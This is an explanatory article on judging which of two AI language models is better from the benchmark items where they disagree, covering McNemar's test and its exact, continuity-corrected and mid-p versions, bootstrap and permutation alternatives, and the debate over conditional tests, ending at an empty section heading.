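# Judging which of two AI models is better from the items where they disagree

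## What does it mean to compare two models on the items where they disagree?

Benchmarks are the usual way to measure what an AI language model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a program or a human grader marks each of a model's answers right or wrong. A model's accuracy is the share of items it solves. Public leaderboards rank models by accuracy, and neighbouring models often differ by less than a percentage point. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) gives a typical case, with one model at 78.3% and another at 77.5%, and notes that people base headlines and product decisions on such gaps.

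Two models tested on the same benchmark tend to solve and fail many of the same items. These shared results add equally to both scores, so the accuracy gap, the difference between the two scores in percentage points, comes entirely from the items that exactly one model solves. These items are called disagreements, or discordant items in statistics. A paired comparison uses both models' results on each item, whereas an unpaired comparison uses only the two totals.

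The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for this situation in 1947, but AI developers have been slow to adopt it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes an industry habit of putting the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

### The two-by-two table

Every item falls into one of four cells, depending on which of the two models solves it.

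| | Model B solves it | Model B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A solves it** | both solve: a | only A solves: b |
| **Model A fails it** | only B solves: c | neither solves: d |

The four counts add up to N, the number of items in the benchmark. Model A solves a + b items and model B solves a + c, so the accuracy gap is

(a + b)/N − (a + c)/N = (b − c)/N.

The items that both models solve cancel in the subtraction, and the items that neither solves never entered either total.

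*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting a model to translate problems into formal code. In the paper's illustration, both methods solve 7 of 20 items, only the new method solves 8, only the old one solves 1, and neither solves 4. The new method scores 15 out of 20 and the old one 8, a gap of 35 percentage points. The counts of items where the methods disagree give the same gap directly, as (8 − 1)/20.

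### The same lead from different disagreements

Take an invented benchmark of 500 items, on which model A scores 78% and model B 76%. A has solved 390 items and B 380, so b − c must equal 10. The two scores fix nothing else about b and c. Suppose that A alone solves 30 items and B alone solves 20. The full table is then:

| Invented example, 30–20 split | B solves it | B fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
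| **A solves it** | 360 | 30 | 390 |
| **A fails it** | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| **Total** | 380 | 120 | 500 |

A 10–0 split would produce the same two scores, and so would 18–8 or 60–50. The number of items that only B solved could be anything from 0 to 110 without changing either total.

| Invented example: only A – only B | Both solve | Neither solves | Disagreement rate | A's share of the disagreements | Correlation of results |
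|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 380 | 110 | 2.0% | 100% | 0.95 |
| 18–8 | 372 | 102 | 5.2% | 69% | 0.85 |
| 30–20 | 360 | 90 | 10.0% | 60% | 0.72 |
| 60–50 | 330 | 60 | 22.0% | 55% | 0.38 |

The disagreement rate is (b + c)/N, and A's win share, the fraction of disagreements it wins, is b/(b + c). The last column is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two models' right-or-wrong results. It is 0 when one model's result on an item does not help predict the other's, and it approaches 1 as the two sets of results become identical.

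These are different situations for anyone choosing between the models. With a 10–0 split, B solves no item that A fails. With 60–50, B solves fifty items that A fails, and A leads by only ten of the 110 items where they disagree. The evidence that A is better is also much stronger with the 10–0 split (the p-value, explained below, is about 0.002 for 10–0 and about 0.39 for 60–50).

On a real leaderboard, similar accuracy gaps can come from very different numbers of disagreements. Kotawala lists the discordant counts for neighbouring models in the top ten of a public leaderboard on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The model calme-3.1-78b leads CalmeRys-78B-Orpo by 1.73 points, on a split of 284 to 76. Reflection-70B leads Arcee-Blitz by 1.88 points, on a split of 1,680 to 1,454, with almost nine times as many disagreements. Across the nine neighbouring pairs,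 the disagreement rate ranges from 0.4% to 26%, and the lowest rate is between two models that, judging by their names, are variants of one family.

Two test-takers with the same accuracy can still disagree on many items. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of question answering over document collections, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a human baseline both scored about 82% on 500 questions, but on 107 of them one was right and the other wrong.

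### Why there is anything to test

A solved ten more of the 500 invented items than B, and there is no uncertainty about that count. Kotawala points out that unless the items stand for a larger population of possible items, the gap is a fixed quantity and a hypothesis test has no purpose. The gap becomes uncertain when the reader wants it to apply to other items that the benchmark could just as well have included. Miller imagines the questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population". Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, calls this a "question universe". A model's true accuracy is then its average over that universe, and its benchmark score is an estimate of that accuracy.

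Treating benchmark items as a random sample is an idealisation, since benchmark builders write and collect questions instead of sampling them. It also does not suit every purpose. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two exceptions, a driving test whose questions are public and a list of important open problems. In both, the particular items are what matter. With most benchmarks, a buyer or researcher wants to know about the ability behind the score.

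The draw of items alone can produce a small gap between two models' scores. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B 52. If A has an even chance of being right on each question drawn, its score varies between sets of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is within normal chance variation. This holds even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents a software library of the same name, a gap of 2 points is still frequently within the noise on benchmarks of a few thousand items.

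A test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real difference. Here that means the two models are equally accurate over the whole population of items. If so, a disagreement is as likely to favor A as B, and the disagreements should behave like tosses of a fair coin.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. In the 20-item illustration by Vaccarino and colleagues, the nine disagreements split 8–1. Nine coin tosses can fall in 512 equally likely sequences, and 20 of those are at least as uneven as 8–1, counting both directions, so the p-value is 20/512, or 0.039. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the two models are equal. A large p-value doesn't show that they are equal either, because a small real difference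 will often produce a split that chance could easily produce.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeatedly drew new benchmarks and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a single model, Miller takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error of a score p on N items is √(p(1 − p)/N). Model A's hypothetical score of 78% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.85 points, so its interval runs from 74.4% to 81.6%.

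The lead can still be meaningful even though Model B's 76% lies well inside that interval. A's interval allows for the luck of drawing an easy or a hard set of items, but both models took the same set, and an easy set raises both scores. Wang compares this to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence that one student is better.

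The gain has an exact form. When two models take the same items, the variance of the difference between their results on an item is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term and so overstates the noise. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. Translated into the invented example, those correlations mean splits between about 67–57 and about 32–22. More recent models fall in the same range: Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested fifteen models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on 200 questions from MMLU-Pro. The second figure matches the 60–50 row of the table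 above. A lead between two frontier models is thus much more likely to look like 60–50 or 30–20 than like 10–0, a pattern to expect mainly between versions of one model.

### Disagreement in score and disagreement in answer

So far "disagree" has meant that one model is right and the other wrong. In this literature it can also mean that the models give different answers, and figures for the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is C, model A picks B, and model B picks D. The models disagree in answer but agree in score, because both get zero. If each question has one correct answer, every disagreement in score is also a disagreement in answer. The rate of disagreement in answer is therefore at least as high as the rate of disagreement in score, and the difference is the share of items that both models get wrong with different answers.

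The right measure depends on the purpose. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how similar models are. They criticise an established measure, error consistency, because it records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two models that fail every item therefore count as perfectly consistent, even if their wrong answers are completely different. This criticism is fair for measuring similarity. But whether each answer is right or wrong is what matters for deciding which model is more accurate, because two different wrong answers favour neither model.

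In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models of similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions. They report disagreement on 16% to 66% of items, and on 16% to 38% among the top models. They counted the questions on which two models "provide different answers", including questions both models get wrong, so these percentages are not disagreement rates in the sense of (b + c)/N. Yang and Wang conclude that models with equal scores get different subsets of the questions right, but their count alone cannot establish this. Two models with 62% accuracy that failed exactly the same items could give different answers on up to 38% of the benchmark and still have the same score on every item.

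That extreme is unrealistic, and Kotawala's counts show that unrelated models solve different items, with some pairs differing in score on about a quarter of MMLU-Pro. So the conclusion is broadly right, but the percentages overstate it. They also describe weaker models than today's, since "top" in that study means accuracy above 60%, while the best model in Chen's MMLU-Pro test reached 85%. Two models at 85% can give different answers on at most 30% of items, because at least one must be wrong wherever they differ.

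How often do two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer? Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing among wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard 2 (Hugging Face) | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

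Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict without having anything special in common, because a multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong option. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this by estimating chance agreement from the wrong answers of all the other models in their set of 38. They also measure separately how often both models fail when at least one does, and how often the two give the same answer when both fail. Only the first can be calculated from the two-by-two table. In the invented 30–20 example, it is 90 out of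 140, or 64%.

The shared-error rates show how far disagreement in answer can exceed disagreement in score. In the same invented example, the models disagree in score on 50 items, or 10%, and both fail another 90. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 90, as on HELM, they differ in answer on 36 more items, which brings the total to 17%. At the Hugging Face rate, the total is about 20%. A reader who mistook either total for (b + c)/N would think the models disagreed in score about twice as often as they do.

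Some items do not separate any pair of models. Chen found 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%) that all 67 models tested got wrong. In a two-by-two table comparing any two of those models, all 17 fall in the cell for items that neither solves.

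## Which test should be run on the disagreements?

The usual test is McNemar's, which comes in several versions that can lead to different conclusions in a close case. All of them rest on the coin-toss argument that equally accurate models are equally likely to win a disagreement. Let P_b be the probability that a randomly drawn item is one that only model A solves, P_c the probability that only B solves it, and P_a the probability that both do. A's true accuracy is P_a + P_b and B's is P_a + P_c, so the accuracies are equal exactly when P_b = P_c. A's chance of winning a disagreement is P_b/(P_b + P_c), which is then one half. The converse also holds. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, a study of compressed models, that one model is more accurate than another if and only if it wins more than half of their disagreements in the long run.

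If the items are independent draws, the number of disagreements that A wins, b, follows a binomial distribution with D = b + c trials and a success probability of 1/2. The chance that A wins exactly k of the D disagreements is C(D, k)/2^D, where C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of D.

### The exact test

The exact test adds up the probabilities of every split at least as lopsided as the observed one. With m as the smaller of b and c, the two-sided p-value is

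p = 2 × [C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, m)] / 2^D,

and p is 1 when b = c. In the invented example of 500 items, the 18–8 split has D = 26 and m = 8. There are 67,108,864 possible sequences of 26 tosses, and in 2,533,987 of them model B wins eight or fewer. Doubling that share gives p = 0.076. The same formula yields the 0.002 and 0.39 given earlier for 10–0 and 60–50, and it gives 0.20 for 30–20. On the same two scores, 78% and 76%, only the 10–0 split is significant.

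The formula also limits how much evidence a few disagreements can provide. A 5–0 split has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, so two models that disagree on five or fewer items can't differ significantly at the 0.05 level under the exact two-sided test. A significant result requires at least six disagreements, and a 6–0 split gives a p-value of 0.031.

Splits this small occur between current models. Shaoliang Yang and Jun Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested 14 models on mechanics problems and compared them with the exact test. (They are not the Yang and Wang of *Benchmark Illusion*.) On 25 solvable problems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the older Sonnet 5 by 11–0, and Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 6–0. The 6–0 split is just significant on its own, but not after the p-value is adjusted for the six comparisons in the set (p = 0.16), a correction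 that a later section explains.

The main assumption is independence between items. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents respect limits on their authority, applies the exact test to 45 pairs of scenarios and states that the 45 results must be independent of one another. The two models' results on the same item need not be independent, because the test is based on how they differ.

### McNemar's statistic, the continuity correction and the mid-p value

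Adding up long binomial sums was hard work in 1947, and McNemar offered a shortcut. If neither model is better, the difference b − c has an average of 0 and a variance of b + c. Squaring the difference and dividing by its variance gives McNemar's statistic,

(b − c)²/(b + c),

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. A value above 3.84 corresponds to p below 0.05. Put another way, the lead in items has to exceed 1.96 × √(b + c), or roughly twice the square root of the number of disagreements. With 110 disagreements that means a lead of at least 22 items (66–44, since 21 is not a possible lead), and with 50 it means 14 (32–18).

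The approximation replaces a staircase with a smooth curve. For a given number of disagreements, b − c moves only in steps of two, so Edwards proposed in 1948 to subtract half a step before squaring:

(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c).

This is the continuity-corrected version. Its p-values closely track those of the exact test.

The mid-p value, which Lancaster proposed for discrete data in 1961, adjusts the exact test in the opposite direction. It counts only half the probability of the observed split, and all the probability of the more lopsided ones. For two-sided tests with b and c unequal, that means subtracting one term from the exact p-value:

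mid-p = exact p − C(D, m)/2^D.

For 18–8 the term is 0.023, which brings 0.076 down to 0.052.

| Invented example: only A – only B | Exact | Continuity-corrected | McNemar's statistic | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 18–8 | 0.076 | 0.078 | 0.0499 | 0.052 |
| 30–20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 60–50 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The four versions of the test agree about significance on three of the four splits. They differ only on 18–8, where A's lead is significant by McNemar's statistic but not by the other three versions. The lead of 10 items just exceeds the statistic's threshold of 1.96 × √26, which is 9.994. This disagreement means little, because p-values of 0.0499 and 0.052 are practically the same evidence and the 0.05 cutoff is arbitrary.

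### How often each version errs

The versions differ because the p-value changes in jumps as the split changes. With 26 disagreements, a 19–7 split has an exact p-value of 0.029 and an 18–8 split has one of 0.076. A test that must never give more than 5% false alarms therefore needs at least a 19–7 split for significance, and its actual false-alarm rate is 2.9%. McNemar's statistic also counts 18–8 as significant, so its false-alarm rate is 7.6% at 26 disagreements, but it is 4.3% at 25. Nobody fixes the number of disagreements in advance, so over many benchmarks McNemar's deviations above and below 5% largely average out.

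To assess how the tests perform on average, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, computed false-alarm rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs), success probability and strength of association. They enumerated every possible outcome instead of simulating. They also computed power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. The nominal false-alarm rate was 5% throughout.

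| Version | Average false-alarm rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% | Pairs needed for 80% power, 25-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's statistic | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% | 42 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | none | 43 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | none | 49 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | none | 50 |

The exact test's guarantee makes it conservative. Its false-alarm rate was often half the nominal level or less, and it needed about a sixth more pairs than McNemar's statistic to find the same difference. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact and continuity-corrected versions in any situation. They recommend mid-p, or McNemar's plain statistic if frequent but tiny violations of the 5% level are acceptable. They also tested a more elaborate exact method that uses all N items, and found that mid-p did almost as well with far less computation.

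Their averages make the exact test look somewhat worse than it would in practice, as they acknowledge, because the scenarios are weighted heavily toward success rates near 0% and 100%, where disagreements are rare. Their samples are also much smaller than most AI benchmarks. Kotawala simulated benchmarks of 500 items, with accuracies from 50% to 90%, and chose the gaps between models so that a test should find them 80% of the time. In the median setting, McNemar's statistic and mid-p found them 79% of the time, and the exact and continuity-corrected versions 76%. In the least favourable setting, McNemar's statistic and mid-p fell 5 to 6 points short of 80%, and the exact and continuity-corrected versions about 10 points short. All the versions had false-alarm rates within about a point of 5%.

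The penalty shrinks from severe to mild as benchmarks grow, and with hundreds of disagreements it rarely matters which version a researcher runs, though it can. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 items that asks models to pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, Google's Gemma-7B scored 82.47% and Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 82.02%. Kotawala found that Gemma alone solved 295 items and Llama alone solved 249, a gap of 0.46 points.

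| Test on the 295–249 split | p-value or interval | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's statistic | 0.049 | Yes |
| Mid-p | 0.049 | Yes |
| Exact | 0.054 | No |
| Paired bootstrap (explained below) | 95% interval includes zero | No |

Changing the winner of a single item would have made all four methods agree. If one of Gemma's 295 wins had gone to Llama, none of them would have found a significant difference, and if one of Llama's 249 wins had gone to Gemma, all of them would have. On the six other close pairs that Kotawala examined, with gaps of up to two points, the four methods agreed that the difference was not significant.

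### What AI researchers have used

AI researchers were using McNemar's test well before large language models existed. Gillick and Cox proposed it in 1989 for comparing speech recognisers when each recogniser's errors are independent of one another, as in isolated-word recognition. In 1998 Dietterich compared several tests for machine-learning classifiers and recommended McNemar's for algorithms that are impractical to train more than once, a condition that fits large language models well. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) still cites Dietterich in support of the test.

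That paper uses the continuity-corrected version, and so does *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which covers 19 models. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, uses the exact version. Others use the exact test for fewer than 25 disagreements and the continuity-corrected one for 25 or more. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) applies this rule to detectors of AI-written text, and the *evalci* software library has it built in.

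The rule of 25 is harmless but achieves very little. The continuity-corrected test approximates the exact test, so switching between them hardly changes the p-value (for an 18–8 split, 0.076 exact and 0.078 corrected), and a computer can calculate the exact value instantly for any number of disagreements. Researchers who follow the rule use a conservative test however many disagreements there are, and Fagerland and colleagues advise against both versions.

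A conservative test makes it harder to claim an improvement, so a significant result from the exact test is, if anything, safer than it looks. But the conservative versions miss more real differences, which matters when a researcher reads "not significant" as "no difference". The case for mid-p as the default is stronger. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends it, after simulating AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The recommendation is mild, because no method stood out clearly and Wilcoxon's rank-based test was slightly more powerful even on right-or-wrong scores. Arawjo preferred mid-p partly because its results matched the recommended confidence interval much more often.

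The researcher has to choose the version of the test before seeing the split. Someone who computes all four p-values for an 18–8 split and reports the smallest, 0.0499, has in effect run the most lenient version, with its higher rate of false alarms.

### When a one-sided test is legitimate

All the p-values so far are two-sided, so they count lopsided splits in either direction. A one-sided test counts only splits that favour one particular model. Because the coin is symmetric, this halves the exact p-value, from 0.076 to 0.038 for the 18–8 split.

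Kübler and colleagues make a good case for the one-sided test in their setting. Engineers often compress a model to reduce the compute it needs, for example by quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision. They then want to know whether the compressed version is worse. The direction of the test is fixed before anyone runs the benchmark, and an apparent improvement would lead to the same decision as no change, which is to ship the compressed model. In the invented example, if B were a compressed copy of A, an 18–8 split would be significant evidence that compression had made the model worse.

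Halving the p-value is not valid on a leaderboard, because the researcher typically looks at the scores first and then tests whether the leading model is better. Since either model could have come out ahead, a one-sided test at 5% has a false-alarm rate of up to 10%.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test affected one of Kübler and colleagues' main findings, that their method can detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3%. They compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version whose cache, the store of intermediate results that a model keeps while it writes, was compressed. Over 20,282 items from several benchmarks, the original alone solved 453 and the compressed version alone solved 395, a drop of 0.29 points. The one-sided p-value is 0.025, but the two-sided exact value is 0.0502, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The one-sided value is the right one for testing whether compression reduced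 accuracy, but a reader who wants to rank the two models should use the two-sided value.

Their result for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B does not depend on such choices. With the same kind of compression, it lost 0.79 points over 25,282 items. Only the original model was right on 1,241 items and only the compressed one on 1,042, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.000017. Earlier work used a rule of thumb that treated drops of up to two points as negligible, which would have included this one. Kübler and colleagues also caution that a model that barely passes the test may still have lost a little accuracy.

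### Scores that are not simply right or wrong

Many benchmarks give graded scores, such as 0.62 for a summary's overlap with a reference text or one to five points on a rubric. Disagreements then vary in size, so counting them is no longer enough. The natural starting point is the difference between A's score and B's on each item.

**The permutation test** generalises the coin toss. If the two models are interchangeable, A's score on an item could just as well have been B's, so the sign of each difference is arbitrary. The test flips the signs at random many times, computes the average difference each time, and finds the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. With only a few items, a computer can try every sign pattern instead. *evalci* does this for up to 12 items (4,096 patterns) and draws patterns at random for longer lists.

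For right-or-wrong scores, this is the same as the exact test. Items on which the models agree have a difference of zero, so flipping the sign changes nothing. Each disagreement is a +1 or a −1, whose sign the test flips with probability one half. Kübler and colleagues checked this on synthetic data and got a p-value of 0.2192 from random flips and 0.2201 from the binomial formula. With 100,000 random patterns of flips, however, the p-value cannot be smaller than about 0.00001.

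**The paired bootstrap** simulates a new draw of the benchmark. It samples N items from the benchmark with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the gap between the two models' scores on this new set. After, say, 10,000 repetitions, the observed gap is significant if the interval containing the middle 95% of the resampled gaps excludes zero. The method works for any kind of score. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, it was as well calibrated and as powerful as McNemar's statistic, and Kotawala recommends it for graded scores.

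The bootstrap breaks down when disagreements are few. Suppose two models differ on only four of 500 items and A wins all four. Four flips of a fair coin all match one time in eight, so the exact p-value is 0.125. But A is ahead in every resampled benchmark that contains any of the four items, and the chance of drawing none of them is only 1.8%. The bootstrap interval therefore excludes zero, which makes the 4–0 split significant. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how the wording of requests affects email agents, uses the exact test for this reason. Its 114 comparisons on one dataset had a median of 18 disagreements, and 20 of those comparisons had fewer than ten.

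Arawjo, whose simulations support the same conclusion, strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. When two models were scored right or wrong, the ordinary bootstrap's nominal 95% intervals contained the true gap between them 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. Some of the simulated scenarios were deliberately extreme. On samples from real benchmark results, coverage was 83% with 15 items and about 95% with 80 or more, so the warning matters most for the small, home-made test sets that developers often use.

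Arawjo recommends Wilcoxon's signed-rank test for graded scores on such small sets. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then compares the total rank of A's wins with that of B's. A large win counts for more than a small one, but a single enormous difference can't dominate the result. The paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, performed about as well in the simulations. *MameLoshnLM* uses the t-test for its graded translation measures and McNemar's test for its right-or-wrong ones.

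Some researchers avoid these methods by converting graded scores to right or wrong with a pass mark, or by counting which model scored higher on each item. Both throw away information. With a pass mark of 0.5, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 disappears, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a full loss. Counting wins treats 0.9 against 0.1 the same as 0.60 against 0.59.

Kübler and colleagues measured the loss on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each answer by its overlap with the closest correct reference answer, and compared Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 59.2%, with two quantised versions.

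| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average score | p-value, permutation test | p-value, counting wins | p-value, pass mark of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 55.3% | 0.00001 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| 8-bit weights | 58.2% | 0.0014 | 0.0018 | 0.047 |

With a pass mark, a loss of four points gave nearly the same p-value as a loss of one. All six results are below 0.05, so the cruder methods would not have changed the verdict on this benchmark. They would have changed it in a synthetic example with a smaller loss, where counting wins gave a p-value of 0.073 and the permutation test gave 0.007.

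A pass mark makes sense when the application has one. If translations below some quality are useless and all those above it are fine, the buyer cares about the share of usable translations, and McNemar's test is the right way to compare the models on that share. The problem is cutting scores at 0.5 just to use a familiar test.

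## Can the items on which both models agree be ignored?

McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. With an 18–8 split on 500 items, the other 474 results do not affect the p-value, which some statisticians have found hard to accept. Leaving them out is correct if the only question is which model is better, but estimating how much better requires them.

### Why the evidence stays the same without them

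Kübler and colleagues give a short proof. Score each item +1 if only model A solves it, −1 if only model B does, and 0 if the models agree. The average of these scores is the accuracy gap. Write δ for the true gap and r for the true disagreement rate. The variance of a single item's score is r − δ², which is simply r when the models are equally accurate. The average over N items then has a standard deviation of √(r/N), and the signal-to-noise ratio is

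δ / √(r/N) = δ × √(N/r).

Now delete every item on which the models agree. The number of items falls from N to Nr. The gap rises from δ to δ/r, because the same lead is spread over fewer items, and the disagreement rate becomes 1. The new ratio is

(δ/r) × √(Nr) = δ × √(N/r),

the same as before. In large samples the power of the test depends only on this ratio and the chosen significance level, so the deletion costs nothing. In terms of counts, the ratio is (b − c)/√(b + c), the square root of McNemar's statistic, and N has dropped out of it.

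| Invented example, 18–8 split | Accuracy gap | Standard deviation if the models are equal | Ratio | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 items (disagreements only) | 38.5 points | 19.6 points | 1.96 | 0.076 |
| 500 items | 2.0 points | 1.02 points | 1.96 | 0.076 |
| 5,000 items | 0.2 points | 0.10 points | 1.96 | 0.076 |

Deleting the agreements leaves the result exactly unchanged only when the noise is calculated as if the models were equal, as in McNemar's test. An ordinary paired z-test estimates the variance from the data and so keeps the δ² term. That term is negligible on all 500 items but not on the 26 disagreements alone, where the gap δ is much larger. On the 18–8 split, the z-test gives a p-value of 0.049 with all 500 items and 0.034 with the disagreements alone. Anyone who deletes the agreements should therefore use a version of McNemar's test.

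Some items are far harder than others, but Fagerland and colleagues note that allowing for this does not change the statistic. If each item gets its own small table, with its own difficulty, the standard method for combining such tables (the Mantel–Haenszel test) gives McNemar's formula.

### What the agreements say about size

The accuracy gap depends on two quantities, the disagreement rate and model A's win share:

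gap = disagreement rate × (2 × win share − 1).

A win share of 70% therefore means a lead of 0.4 times the disagreement rate. Among the neighbouring leaderboard models that Kotawala examined, the disagreement rate ran from 0.4% to 26%, so the same 70% would mean a lead of anywhere from 0.16 to 10.4 points. The win share can be very misleading on its own. In the two real pairs with leads of 1.73 and 1.88 points, the leader won 79% and 54% of the disagreements, respectively.

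A 2-point lead means 20 more solved tasks per thousand, and a 0.2-point lead means two more. If model A costs noticeably more to run, the larger lead might justify the price and the smaller one probably would not, even though the p-values are identical. The agreements also limit how large the true gap can plausibly be. When two models get the same result on 4,974 of 5,000 items, we can rule out a true gap of several points (the next section gives an interval for the gap).

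It also matters whether the models both solve or both fail the items they agree on. Suppose both models solve all 474 agreed items in the 500-item example. Model A then fails 8 items and model B fails 18, so B fails 2.25 times as often. If they both solve 372 and both fail 102, as in the original example, A fails 110 items and B fails 120, so B's failure rate is only 1.09 times A's. The manual page *McNemar Chi-square and Exact test for Matched Pairs* for the statistics package StatsDirect gives b/c as an estimate of relative risk. b/c is 2.25 in both cases, but it equals the ratio of the failure rates only when the models have no failures in common.

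The ratio b/c has an exact meaning under a different model of the data, in which A's odds of solving any item are a fixed multiple of B's, however hard the item is. The best estimate of that multiple is b/c, and the agreed items drop out of the calculation. Kartsonaki and Cox (2020) note in *Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* that formulating the comparison in logistic terms (that is, in odds) leads to an analysis that discards concordant pairs. But the same multiple produces different gaps in accuracy depending on how hard the item is. If A's odds are 2.25 times B's, A has a 69% chance on an item where B has 50%, and a 99.6% chance where B has 99%. To turn the multiple into points of accuracy, a researcher needs to know how hard the items are for both models, and most of that information is in the agreed items.

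### The dispute over conditional tests

All the versions of McNemar's test described so far are conditional, meaning that they take the number of disagreements as given. They compare the 18–8 split with the other ways 26 disagreements could have been divided between the two models. But nobody fixed that number in advance, and another draw of 500 items might have produced 19 or 33 disagreements.

Suissa and Shuster proposed an exact test in 1991 that allows for this, and Fagerland and colleagues describe how it works. The researcher computes McNemar's ratio for the observed table, which is 1.96 for 18–8, and assumes a value for the true disagreement rate. The researcher then adds up the probabilities of all tables with N items whose ratio is at least that large, whatever their number of disagreements. Since the true rate is unknown, the researcher repeats the sum for every rate between 0 and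 1 and keeps the largest result, doubling it for a two-sided test. The items on which both models agree enter the calculation because they count toward N.

The choice of test can determine whether a result is significant at the 5% level. In a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, seven developed over-reactive airways and one recovered from them. The conditional exact test on this 7–1 split gives a p-value of 0.070, and Suissa and Shuster's test gives 0.035. In another study, of 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, the split was 16–6 and the same tests gave 0.053 and 0.034. Suissa and Shuster's test performed about as well as mid-p over all the scenarios that Fagerland and colleagues worked through, with an average false-alarm rate of 3.7%.

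The 18–8 split shows that the agreements contain little evidence, even though the unconditional p-values are lower. On the 26 disagreements alone, the unconditional p-value is 0.076, the same as the conditional one. It falls to just above 0.05 with 500 items and is still just above 0.05 with 5,000, so the 4,500 further agreements make no real difference. The p-value falls because the test averages over different numbers of disagreements, which smooths out the jumps in the p-value. Using the mid-p value (0.052 for this split) has almost the same effect.

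The case for conditioning is that the number of disagreements shows how much two models differ, not which is better. A conditional test also keeps its guarantee whatever the true disagreement rate is. *On the Logical Justification of Conditional Tests for Two-By-Two Contingency Tables* (Greenland, 1991) adds a causal argument. Under some models of how a treatment works, an unconditional test can support the conclusion that the treatment will affect some people in the population even though the data do not show that it affected anyone in the sample, which Greenland calls absurd. This argument is about two-by-two tables in general and has less force for benchmarks, where both models attempt every item and the researcher can see where they differ. In a trial, a patient usually gets only one treatment, so nobody sees what the other would have done.

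Berger and Sidik (2003), in *Exact unconditional tests for a 2 × 2 matched-pairs design*, studied four unconditional tests for one-sided questions, which are harder because there are two unknown quantities to allow for instead of one. Agresti and Min (2004) examined the effects of "paired identical observations", which here are the items on which both models agree. They concluded that such pairs can change the estimated size of an effect and its standard error, but have little or no influence on its significance. For benchmarks too, a researcher who uses mid-p loses almost nothing by leaving the agreements out of the test, but needs them to report the gap between the models.

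### Ties in the sign test

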